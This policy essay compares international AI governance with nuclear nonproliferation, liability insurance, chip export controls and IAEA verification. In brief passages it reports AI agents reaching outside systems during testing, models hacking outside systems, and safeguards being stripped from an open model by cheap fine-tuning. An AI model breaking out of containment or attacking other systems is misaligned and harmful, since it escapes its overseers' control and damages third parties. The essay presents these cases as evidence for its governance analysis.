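Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to separate. The NPT promised its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for jobs such as digging canals. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a device and called it peaceful. The 1996 test-ban treaty, which has not come into force, would forbid all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. France separates plutonium, which can also be used in bombs,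 for its civilian reactors.

Röhrlich gives good reason not to give up for lack of a ready-made line, but negotiators still might not find one for AI. The nuclear line is based on quantities that instruments can measure, such as the percentage of enrichment, and a state needs a plant to change them. A tester may find that an AI model refuses dangerous requests, but as Klyman and Piliero note, someone with its weights can cheaply remove such safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data. Negotiators would therefore have to base the line on what a model can do without its safeguards, or rely on developers to keep the weights secret.

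### Rules for the frontier alone

Another reply is that a regime could leave most AI alone, as the authority that OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023 would have done. A bank's fraud detector, for example, would fall far below the authority's threshold for oversight, so most of the harm that critics fear from broad controls would not arise.

Kahn and Horowitz answer that the consequential uses of AI may not require frontier models. If open models released a little later are good enough for most business, criminal and military work, controlling a few leading companies will not limit those uses. Klyman and Piliero observe that many models one generation behind the best are free to download.

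This is a strong answer for misuse, because a rule about this year's models does not affect a criminal who can manage with last year's. It is weaker for loss of control, if the danger first appears in the most capable models. A rule for the frontier would then apply where the danger starts and give others time to prepare before the capability spreads. Kahn and Horowitz themselves say that export controls provide time, and that the policy question is how to use it. The threshold would also need regular revision. A fixed threshold would cover more ordinary products as computing became cheaper, but raising it with the frontier would exempt models that had been dangerous enough to control a year earlier.

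### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether frontier AI deserves special treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Researchers may invent methods quickly, but companies need longer to turn them into reliable products, and longer still to reorganise their work around them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore think society has time to adapt. They prefer resilience, such as better defences against cyberattack, to nonproliferation, which they say would concentrate AI in a few companies and make everyone depend on them.

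The argument about slow adoption is good evidence on jobs and productivity, but it is less reassuring about accidents during development. The OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face while still in testing. Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped them, which supports the case for resilience, but better containment at OpenAI might have stopped them too.

### What restraint would cost

A state that gives up nuclear weapons loses security and prestige, and an ally's protection can make up for part of that loss. It gives up no electricity or ordinary consumer goods. Coal, oil and gas, by contrast, still supply roughly four fifths of the world's energy, so a government that restricts them raises costs for nearly every household and firm until substitutes are ready.

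AI is closer to fossil fuels in this respect. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release in 2022, according to Klyman and Piliero. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the US government had put an AI system at the entrance to its online services. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's plans for selling shares set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Investors who pay such prices are counting on growth and would lose a great deal if governments stopped it.

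Cutting fossil fuels means giving up energy that people already use, whereas a pause in training new frontier models would leave existing models running and mostly delay improvements. It would be more like refusing permits for new coal plants than closing old ones. The delay could still do great harm, since people die when a medical discovery comes late. But restraint is likely to become more expensive as firms build their work around each new generation of models. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to regulate it well, and by the time they do, changing course is expensive.

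### What companies want in each field

Private ownership does not prevent international agreements. The IAEA makes safeguards agreements with states, which must then require their plant operators to keep accounts of nuclear material and admit inspectors. Similarly, oil companies are not parties to the Paris Agreement. Klyman and Piliero suggest the Outer Space Treaty as a model for AI because it holds each state responsible for what its companies do in space.

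A company's interests matter more than who owns it. A nuclear operator has its own reasons to accept some control, because it sells electricity and gains nothing from the spread of bombs, and because a serious accident anywhere can turn the public against the whole industry. A fossil-fuel producer's product does harm in normal use, and the surest way to reduce that harm is to sell less of it. States own many of the largest oil companies, but this has not made their output easier to cut.

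Governments often worry that vaccine makers will produce too little. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine, who would not supply it uninsured, so Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Since 1986 the US has also had a no-fault compensation scheme for injuries from routine childhood vaccines, funded by a tax on each dose.

Like nuclear operators, AI developers fear a disaster that would discredit the whole industry, but they also earn more as use grows, as oil companies do. Some publicise the danger, unlike the oil companies that played down climate change. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, Basu reports, though such a warning also helps protect a company against shareholder lawsuits. Publicising risks in general does not guarantee that managers will act on a particular warning. Basu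 cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Making the owner pay: nuclear liability law

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares AI to civilian nuclear power stations rather than nuclear weapons, partly to avoid the objection that AI lacks the central control and physical limits of a weapons programme. Nuclear accident law shows how states can hold private owners accountable for a disaster that costs more than those owners could pay.

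In the 1950s American utilities hesitated to build reactors because a severe accident could bankrupt them and no insurer would cover all the damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and European states agreed on the Paris Convention in 1960. Nuclear liability laws typically combine five rules:

- The operator alone answers for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Lawyers call this channelling. American law gets much the same result by making the operator's insurance cover the suppliers too.
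- Liability is strict, which means that victims need not prove carelessness.
- A cap limits the total that the operator has to pay.
- The operator must carry insurance.
- The state promises help with damage beyond the private cover.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives the size of the American layers, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the European minimums:

| Who pays | United States | Paris Convention system |
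|---|---|---|
| The operator's insurance | About $500 million | €700 million |
| All operators together | About $13 billion | No such layer |
| The national government | No fixed sum; Congress would decide | €500 million |
| Member states jointly | No such layer | €300 million |

American nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to join INPO. After one utility ignored warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

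Trout wants to adapt this system to AI. Developers of frontier models would bear strict, exclusive and capped liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and they would have to insure against it. His main reason is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of causing $200 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $60 million a year would halve the risk. The safeguard would reduce the expected damage by $100 million a year, which is more than it costs. But it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million a year, so the developer would be better off without it. If the developer had to insure against the full $200 billion, and the insurer based the premium on the risk, the safeguard would lower the premium by $100 million a year, more than enough to cover its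 cost.

This works only if the price follows the risk. A companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), criticises the American government's nuclear indemnity for basing each plant's fee on its maximum power output. An operator who ran the plant more safely paid no less.

For AI risks that no insurer could cover, Trout proposes a government indemnity, with a fee for each training run above a threshold of computing power. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy as long as most other respondents are honest. Since developers would like lower fees, the government could ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

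The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers. Under the standard formula, a project that receives $4 million from one developer gets no public money, but if four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million. Trout accepts that both mechanisms need more testing.

The amount of money involved is a bigger difficulty. Trout wants the cap to be well above what a developer could pay, but doubted in 2024 that a cap far above $200 billion would produce more care. A company worth $1.4 trillion might be able to pay $200 billion, although its value would fall after a disaster. If it could pay, a cap at that level could reduce what it owed. Ordinary insurers supply only about $500 million for an American reactor. The rest of the money for AI would have to come from the developers jointly or from the state. The owners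 of more than 90 reactors share this burden in the nuclear case, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

AI also does poorly on the usual tests of an insurable risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists several, including that losses occur by chance, that the largest possible loss is limited and that customers can afford the premium. Deliberate misuse does not happen by chance, and one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at once. Nuclear insurers also had few accidents to learn from, so they modelled the causes of accidents and sent engineers to inspect plants. Nobody can yet trace an AI model's failures as well as engineers can trace a reactor's. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

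Insurance may even increase risk, because a company whose insurer covers its losses has less reason to be careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore argues for a narrow requirement. A single specialist insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would cover a few major developers for catastrophes only. A developer could not meet the requirement by using an insurer that it alone owned. Trout now works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the question, though he states that the company did not fund the research.

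The nuclear record is also weaker evidence than it seems. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the American system helped the industry grow and earned the government a modest profit. But the system has never had to pay for a large release of radiation, so the profit is little evidence that the fees were high enough. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including clean-up and decommissioning, above 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the two private American layers combined.

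### The White House accord

The US government began with a much lighter approach to private ownership. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
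2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it includes no penalties, supervising agency or certification. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

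On paper the layers resemble the nuclear industry's self-policing, but one body, INPO, inspects every American nuclear plant, whereas each AI company will choose its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who may audit or what independence requires, so an auditor could judge safeguards it had helped to design. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company meets these deadlines, but a company could meet them with a very narrow audit.

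Trout attributes the success of nuclear self-policing to peer pressure, public trust that one accident could destroy for the whole industry, and a constant threat of regulatory action. AI companies have shared a reputation problem since the summer's incidents, but the threat of regulation is less certain. The accord allows for later laws. Jay Clayton, who heads the government's new AI task force, has said that developers are responsible if their products hack websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the task force is considering how existing liability law could apply. But under ordinary negligence law, victims would have to prove carelessness, which nuclear law does not require, and developers would not have to insure.

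Most American nuclear plants are privately owned too, so private ownership does not explain why AI developers face so much less control. A utility needs a federal licence to run a reactor and insurance to keep that licence, and its mutual insurer expects it to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). An AI company needs no federal licence to train a frontier model, and could still legally train one if it ignored the accord.

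## Controlling the inputs, from fissile material to AI chips

A government could control what AI developers need to buy without licensing the developers. The nuclear regime relies heavily on this approach, because no state can build a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Many proposals for AI would likewise control advanced chips.

### Why the material for a bomb is hard to get

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power stations use uranium with 3–5% uranium-235, while bombs usually need about 90%. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. The two kinds of atom behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants have to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1%. Modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges,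 where the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect thousands of them.

Of every thousand atoms in natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the other atoms leaves 175, enriched to 4%. Removing another 140 leaves 35 atoms at 20%, and removing 27 more leaves eight, close to weapons grade. Most of the enrichment work is therefore done by the time the uranium can fuel a power station, so a stock of reactor fuel shortens the route to a bomb.

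The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as a rough measure of the amount needed for a first bomb. To produce that much in a year, a state would need about six tonnes of natural uranium and more than 5,000 centrifuges of the early type that Iran installed. A state's breakout time is the shortest time in which it could make enough material for one bomb. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at about a year. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, but this requires a reactor and a plant that can extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

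Uranium enrichment has become easier to hide. The first plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a city. Centrifuges need only a few per cent of that power, and Iran built two centrifuge plants in secret before outsiders exposed them in 2002 and 2009. A secret plant still needs special steel, precision machinery and other goods that few firms make, so suppliers and intelligence services have a chance to notice the orders.

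Export controls restrict what states can buy abroad for a nuclear programme. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting states, including the US and the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members keep two lists of controlled goods. The first covers goods made specially for nuclear work, which members export only if the buyer accepts safeguards. The second covers dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools, and each government considers whether the buyer might use them for a bomb before it grants a licence. These controls don't stop every sale. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before Western governments intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003. Libya gave up its programme, but North Korea built a bomb.

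### Chips in the place of centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the parallel with AI. Developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy, but compute comes from physical chips, which are easy to count and which their holder can stop others from using. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, which makes it hard to conceal.

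Very few firms can make AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other firms' most advanced chips. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. By contrast, each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Chips are the equipment, and the trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium. The argument for controlling them then needs four premises:

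1. Nobody can build a dangerous model without a great many advanced chips.
2. Governments can find those chips and decide who gets them.
3. People without the chips cannot get the finished model in some other way.
4. The number of chips required stays beyond the reach of anyone whom governments fail to watch.

### Whether dangerous models need many chips

Developers' spending is good evidence that the most capable models need large amounts of compute. The compute used for notable models doubled about every six months for more than a decade, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts recent growth for the largest models at about fivefold a year. Companies would be unlikely to pay for this if they knew a cheaper way to stay at the frontier.

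Specialised models can take far less computation to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A similar model for designing pathogens could be dangerous but require too little computation for any chip control to catch. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, addressed this problem by requiring developers to report biological models above 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for general models. Altering a finished model can take even less computation. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

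### Finding chips and withholding them

Chips emit no radiation, so radiation detectors at ports cannot find them, and inspectors cannot check a declared stock by measuring emissions as they do with uranium. Chips also have many lawful uses, and almost everyone who orders them has a harmless purpose, so a suspicious order is harder to recognise than an order for centrifuge parts.

The second difficulty is smaller than it looks. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Controls on these chips would not affect phones, cars or laptops. But gaming chips are becoming more powerful, and a determined developer might link many of them, with some loss of performance.

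Brundage thinks chip supply is much easier to monitor than nuclear supply, because there is one TSMC and one ASML but there are nine nuclear powers. It would be fairer to compare chip suppliers with the 6 to 59 manufacturers of nuclear goods than with states that have built bombs, and that comparison still favours chips. The advantage applies mainly to new chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold, since smuggled chips leave no formal records. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt frontier development. Brundage, who does not call for a halt in his essay, also expects that outsiders could track the ten largest data centres but would find the top hundred much harder.

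Chip export controls already exist, though their purpose differs from that of the nuclear lists. In October 2022 the US barred sales of the chips most useful for AI, and of advanced chipmaking equipment, to Chinese organisations. It tightened the rules a year later. Buyers responded by smuggling chips, buying ones that fell just outside the rules and renting computing power abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which earlier rules had barred, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

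The Soviet Union helped write the nuclear suppliers' rules because it also wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. China, by contrast, is the target of the chip controls and has a strong incentive to escape them by building its own industry. Some critics saw the advanced chip in a Huawei phone in 2023 as evidence that the controls were speeding up that effort, though others replied that it had begun long before. A second supply chain outside American influence would weaken any later agreement that relied on today's few producers. Hatz describes a proposal with a broader purpose, "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict supplies to states that stayed out.

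### Finished models escape the control

Each bomb needs its own uranium, but model weights are easy to copy. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but it can run on only a few. Developers also save many copies during training, and nobody has found a way to prove to another state that all of them have been deleted.

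The most serious difference between the two cases is that anyone who obtains a model's weights can skip training, the process that chip controls are meant to restrict. Knowledge of bomb design has spread without destroying the nonproliferation regime because building a bomb still requires fissile material. Publishing weights is more like giving away enriched uranium than publishing a bomb design, except that weights can be copied and so never run out.

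Developers publish capable models. The research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in an earlier analysis. The gap was wider for cyberattack and cyberdefence skills, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. These figures are averages on tests, and some dangerous abilities may take longer to spread.

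Even when a model is free to download, chip controls can limit how many copies someone runs. One copy is enough to advise a person who wants to make a poison, but attacking thousands of computer networks at once or replacing a laboratory's research staff takes many copies and therefore many chips. Better security at AI companies would help prevent the theft of models, but it would not stop a company from publishing its own.

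### A threshold that wears away

Even if nobody stole or published any weights, developers would need less compute each year to reach the same performance. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ training operations, and a law requires permission for every run of that size. If efficiency improves threefold a year, after three years the same model takes 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it takes 10²⁶ ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10²³. Anyone with enough chips for those smaller runs could then legally train the dangerous model without permission.

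Estimates of the actual rate vary widely:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about threefold a year from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.
- A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. The plausible range ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports.
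- *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and gets anything from twofold to 400-fold, with a median near tenfold. Its authors call this method quite unreliable.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest headline figure.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews such studies and gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

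Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, an H100 performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 43,000 H100s. The table shows how quickly that number would fall if each rate continued, and when a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would be enough for the same run.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after 3 years | H100 chips for a 90-day run after 3 years | Years until 1,000 chips are enough |
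|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 | 3.4 |
| 6× (*From AGI to ASI*) | 4.6 × 10²³ | 200 | 2.1 |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 10²³ | 43 | 1.6 |
| 60× (MIRI) | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 | 0.9 |

Faster chips would shorten these times further, and so would better methods for splitting one training run among several small clusters.

The highest measured rates of progress may overstate what an isolated group could do. MIRI measures how little compute a later model needs to reach a level that an earlier one has already reached. Followers can get there by training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If much of the measured progress comes from distillation, holding back the leaders would slow the followers too.

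Some gains may also appear only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress may come from methods that save more compute as models grow. According to Epoch AI, one comparison found a modern design 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If so, a small group would gain less than the averages suggest. But the experiments were tiny, and the conclusion about frontier models extrapolates from them by a factor of about 100,000.

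AI developers can catch up with rivals quickly. The Chinese open model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index as Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released the previous July. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok, about 86 times as many. It labels the Grok figure speculative, and if Grok's training was unusually wasteful, the comparison overstates Kimi's efficiency.

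Unlike the computing power needed for a given AI capability, the uranium needed for a bomb does not fall severalfold every year. Skilled designers can manage with less than the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms, but physics sets a minimum. Better centrifuges are the closest nuclear equivalent to better algorithms, since they made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide. Centrifuges are easier to control, though, because suppliers can refuse to sell them, while anyone can use an algorithm once somebody publishes it.

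Regulators could lower the threshold as efficiency improves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which proposes a global "pause button", suggests doing this whenever a model reaches a set level of performance with less compute than before. However, each reduction would cover smaller and more numerous clusters, and if a single consumer chip were ever enough to reach that level, no threshold would work. Barnett therefore thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would also require limits on efficiency research, perhaps enforced through regular interviews with researchers. This would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and the American government's failure to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s suggests that it would also be hard to enforce.

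### Pathogens and the physical step

Pathogens are more like model weights than uranium is. They copy themselves, so a laboratory can grow any quantity from one vial, and an inspector would learn little from weighing its stock. Many of their genetic sequences are public. In 2002 American researchers reported building infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, using mail-order DNA.

A genetic sequence in a database cannot infect anyone until someone makes it into DNA, and most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Some of these companies screen each order against a list of sequences from dangerous organisms. If an order matches, they check who the customer is and whether the work is legitimate, and they can refuse to supply it. A group of leading companies has screened voluntarily since 2009. Buyers can still look for a company that does not screen, split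 an order among several suppliers, or use a machine to make the DNA in their own laboratory. The lists also become outdated. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them, and its makers had to update it.

Weights also have to be run on physical equipment to be of any use, so companies that rent out computing could check large customers much as DNA companies do. The 2023 executive order planned such checks for foreign customers. But a computing company would learn little beyond how much computing a customer wants, while a DNA company can tell from an order what the customer is making. The checks would also miss anyone who already owns a few suitable chips and doesn't need to rent.

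The same idea may work better when applied to a physical step that the harm requires, as in DNA screening. A terrorist who has learned from an AI model how to design a virus still needs the DNA, whether he rented, stole or downloaded the model. Screening therefore keeps some of its value even after dangerous weights have spread. It doesn't help against cyberattacks, which need no special material.

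### Fossil fuels and controls on use

Climate policy mostly applies to emissions rather than the supply of fossil fuels. The Paris Agreement asks states for emissions targets and does not mention coal, oil or gas. Carbon taxes and tradable permits put a price on emissions. Supply is hard to restrict, even though there are far fewer mines and wells than exhaust pipes and fuel is easy to measure, because dozens of countries have deposits. If one country stops drilling, the price rises and the others sell more.

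Supply controls worked better for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits their production and trade. Relatively few companies made these chemicals, and those companies soon had substitutes to sell. Advanced chips also come from few producers but have no good substitute, so restricting them is feasible but expensive. Restricting chips is also a less precise way to prevent harm than restricting fuel, because every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm, while most of the work that chips do is harmless. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls to cover only industrial-scale AI computing.

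They also explain why rules on the use of AI, the counterpart of emissions limits, would not be enough. Regulators cannot find every copy of a model, and a model could do severe damage inside the company that built it, before anyone outside has used it.

### Which dangers, and for how long

Like other rules that apply only to frontier AI, input controls are best suited to the risk of losing control of AI systems, as long as more compute keeps producing better models. Efficiency gains let more developers match last year's models, but they also let the developers with the most chips build more capable ones. Input controls could therefore help prevent loss of control for years, even if they no longer limit access to older capabilities. They would weaken sooner if AI systems took over research and made training much more efficient, or if developers learned to spread the largest training runs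 over many small sites.

Controlling chips can delay misuse. If developers keep their weights secret, the table suggests it would take roughly one to three and a half years before a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reproduce a model that takes 43,000 today. At a twofold annual rate, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would take more than five years. If someone publishes a comparable model, the delay shrinks to four to seven months, the time by which open models trail closed ones. Defenders could use even that time to repair software or update DNA screening, but they would have to start before the model appeared.

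Small biological models already use too little computing power to be caught by any practical limit on chips, and discrimination by algorithms doesn't require a frontier model. Denying chips to a large state delays it until its own factories catch up, and nobody can confidently predict when that will happen. Wherever chip controls could help, governments need to know where the chips are. Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now and favour renting computing power to small buyers over selling them chips, because chips scattered among thousands of owners would be very hard to trace later.

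## Verifying that an agreement is kept

Verification means gathering evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. A government that has traced every chip on its territory still has to convince other governments that it is hiding nothing. States have long verified agreements on nuclear material, and most proposals for verifying an AI agreement borrow from the IAEA.

### From declaration to inspection

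Each NPT member without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The state first declares its facilities, except uranium mines, mills and certain waste sites, and submits their designs. Inspectors check the buildings against these designs during and after construction, so that an operator cannot easily add a hidden route for removing material.

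A declaration helps inspectors even when it is false, because a cheating state has to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). When the IAEA investigated a suspected secret reactor in Syria, Syrian officials said large purchases of the mineral barite were for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms. But the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor was destroyed.

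Plant operators then keep accounts of their nuclear material, much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock. From time to time they measure everything on hand and compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 300 and ships 250, it should have 550. If it finds 547, three kilograms are unaccounted for. For fuel rods and other countable objects, the difference should be zero. A plant that handles liquids and powders never gets exactly zero, because every measurement has some error.

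Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that show tampering. If a seal on a container is intact, they do not have to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". An undated IAEA fact sheet lists 25,600 seals, 1,414 cameras and 2,975 verifications in the field.

During a visit, inspectors count and weigh items, point radiation detectors at them and send samples to a laboratory. They take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect whether a state has removed a lot of material from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect whether it has removed a little from many. Some visits come at random times with little notice, which makes it harder for a state to hide missing material by borrowing from another plant or substituting dummy fuel.

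### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing. Baker cites critics who think a bomb-maker could use between an eighth and half as much.

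The timeliness goal is how soon after a diversion the IAEA aims to detect it. It depends roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming that it had already built and tested everything else. The table gives the standard goals from the IAEA's glossary of 2001:

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
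| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

In the first row, the goal is longer than the time the state needs. A well-prepared state could therefore finish the parts before the inspectors noticed, though it would still have to assemble the bomb. The IAEA has since moved to a separate plan for each state and may accept longer intervals where it has found no sign of secret activity.

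### What the accounts can miss

Japan's plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from spent fuel. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% when such a plant balances its plutonium accounts. At Rokkasho's full capacity, that is about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The 80 kilograms is a typical error (one standard deviation), so a plant that has lost nothing will sometimes appear to have lost more than that. The IAEA usually limits false alarms to 5%. If the plant balances its accounts once a year and the errors follow a bell curve, inspectors would have to tolerate any apparent loss below about 132 kilograms. Someone who stole 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. The accounts alone would give a 90% chance of detection only if the thief took about 234 kilograms, or 29 significant quantities.

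Balancing the accounts every month helps detect a sudden theft, since the plant handles only about 670 kilograms in that time and 1% of this is less than 7 kilograms. It is less effective against a thief who takes a little each month, especially if the instruments always err in the same direction. Seals, cameras and detectors inside the plant are needed to detect thefts that the accounts miss.

### Looking for what a state has not declared

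These measures do not detect secret plants. Iraq built undeclared facilities while under safeguards in the 1980s and came close to making a bomb. Its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War allowed inspectors to discover how far it had got. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states may add to their safeguards agreements. States that adopt it must report related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice and swab surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium.

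Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies are irreplaceable for telling inspectors where to go, because the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret sites. The agencies also need the IAEA, because other governments are more likely to believe an international inspector than a rival's intelligence agency.

Finally, the IAEA evaluates the state as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, such as news reports, scientific articles and information from other states. They also work out every plausible route to one significant quantity. For example, a state might remove spent fuel from a declared store, extract the plutonium at a declared plant without reporting it, and turn it into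 metal at a secret site. Analysts judge only whether a route is technically possible, not whether the state wants to take it.

The evaluation can end in what the IAEA calls the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Nearly three decades after the Additional Protocol was introduced, this conclusion is still far from routine. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and 75 of them received it. For 61 others, the agency could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use. An EU statement to the IAEA's board in 2026, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, still gave the number of states with the broader conclusion as 75.

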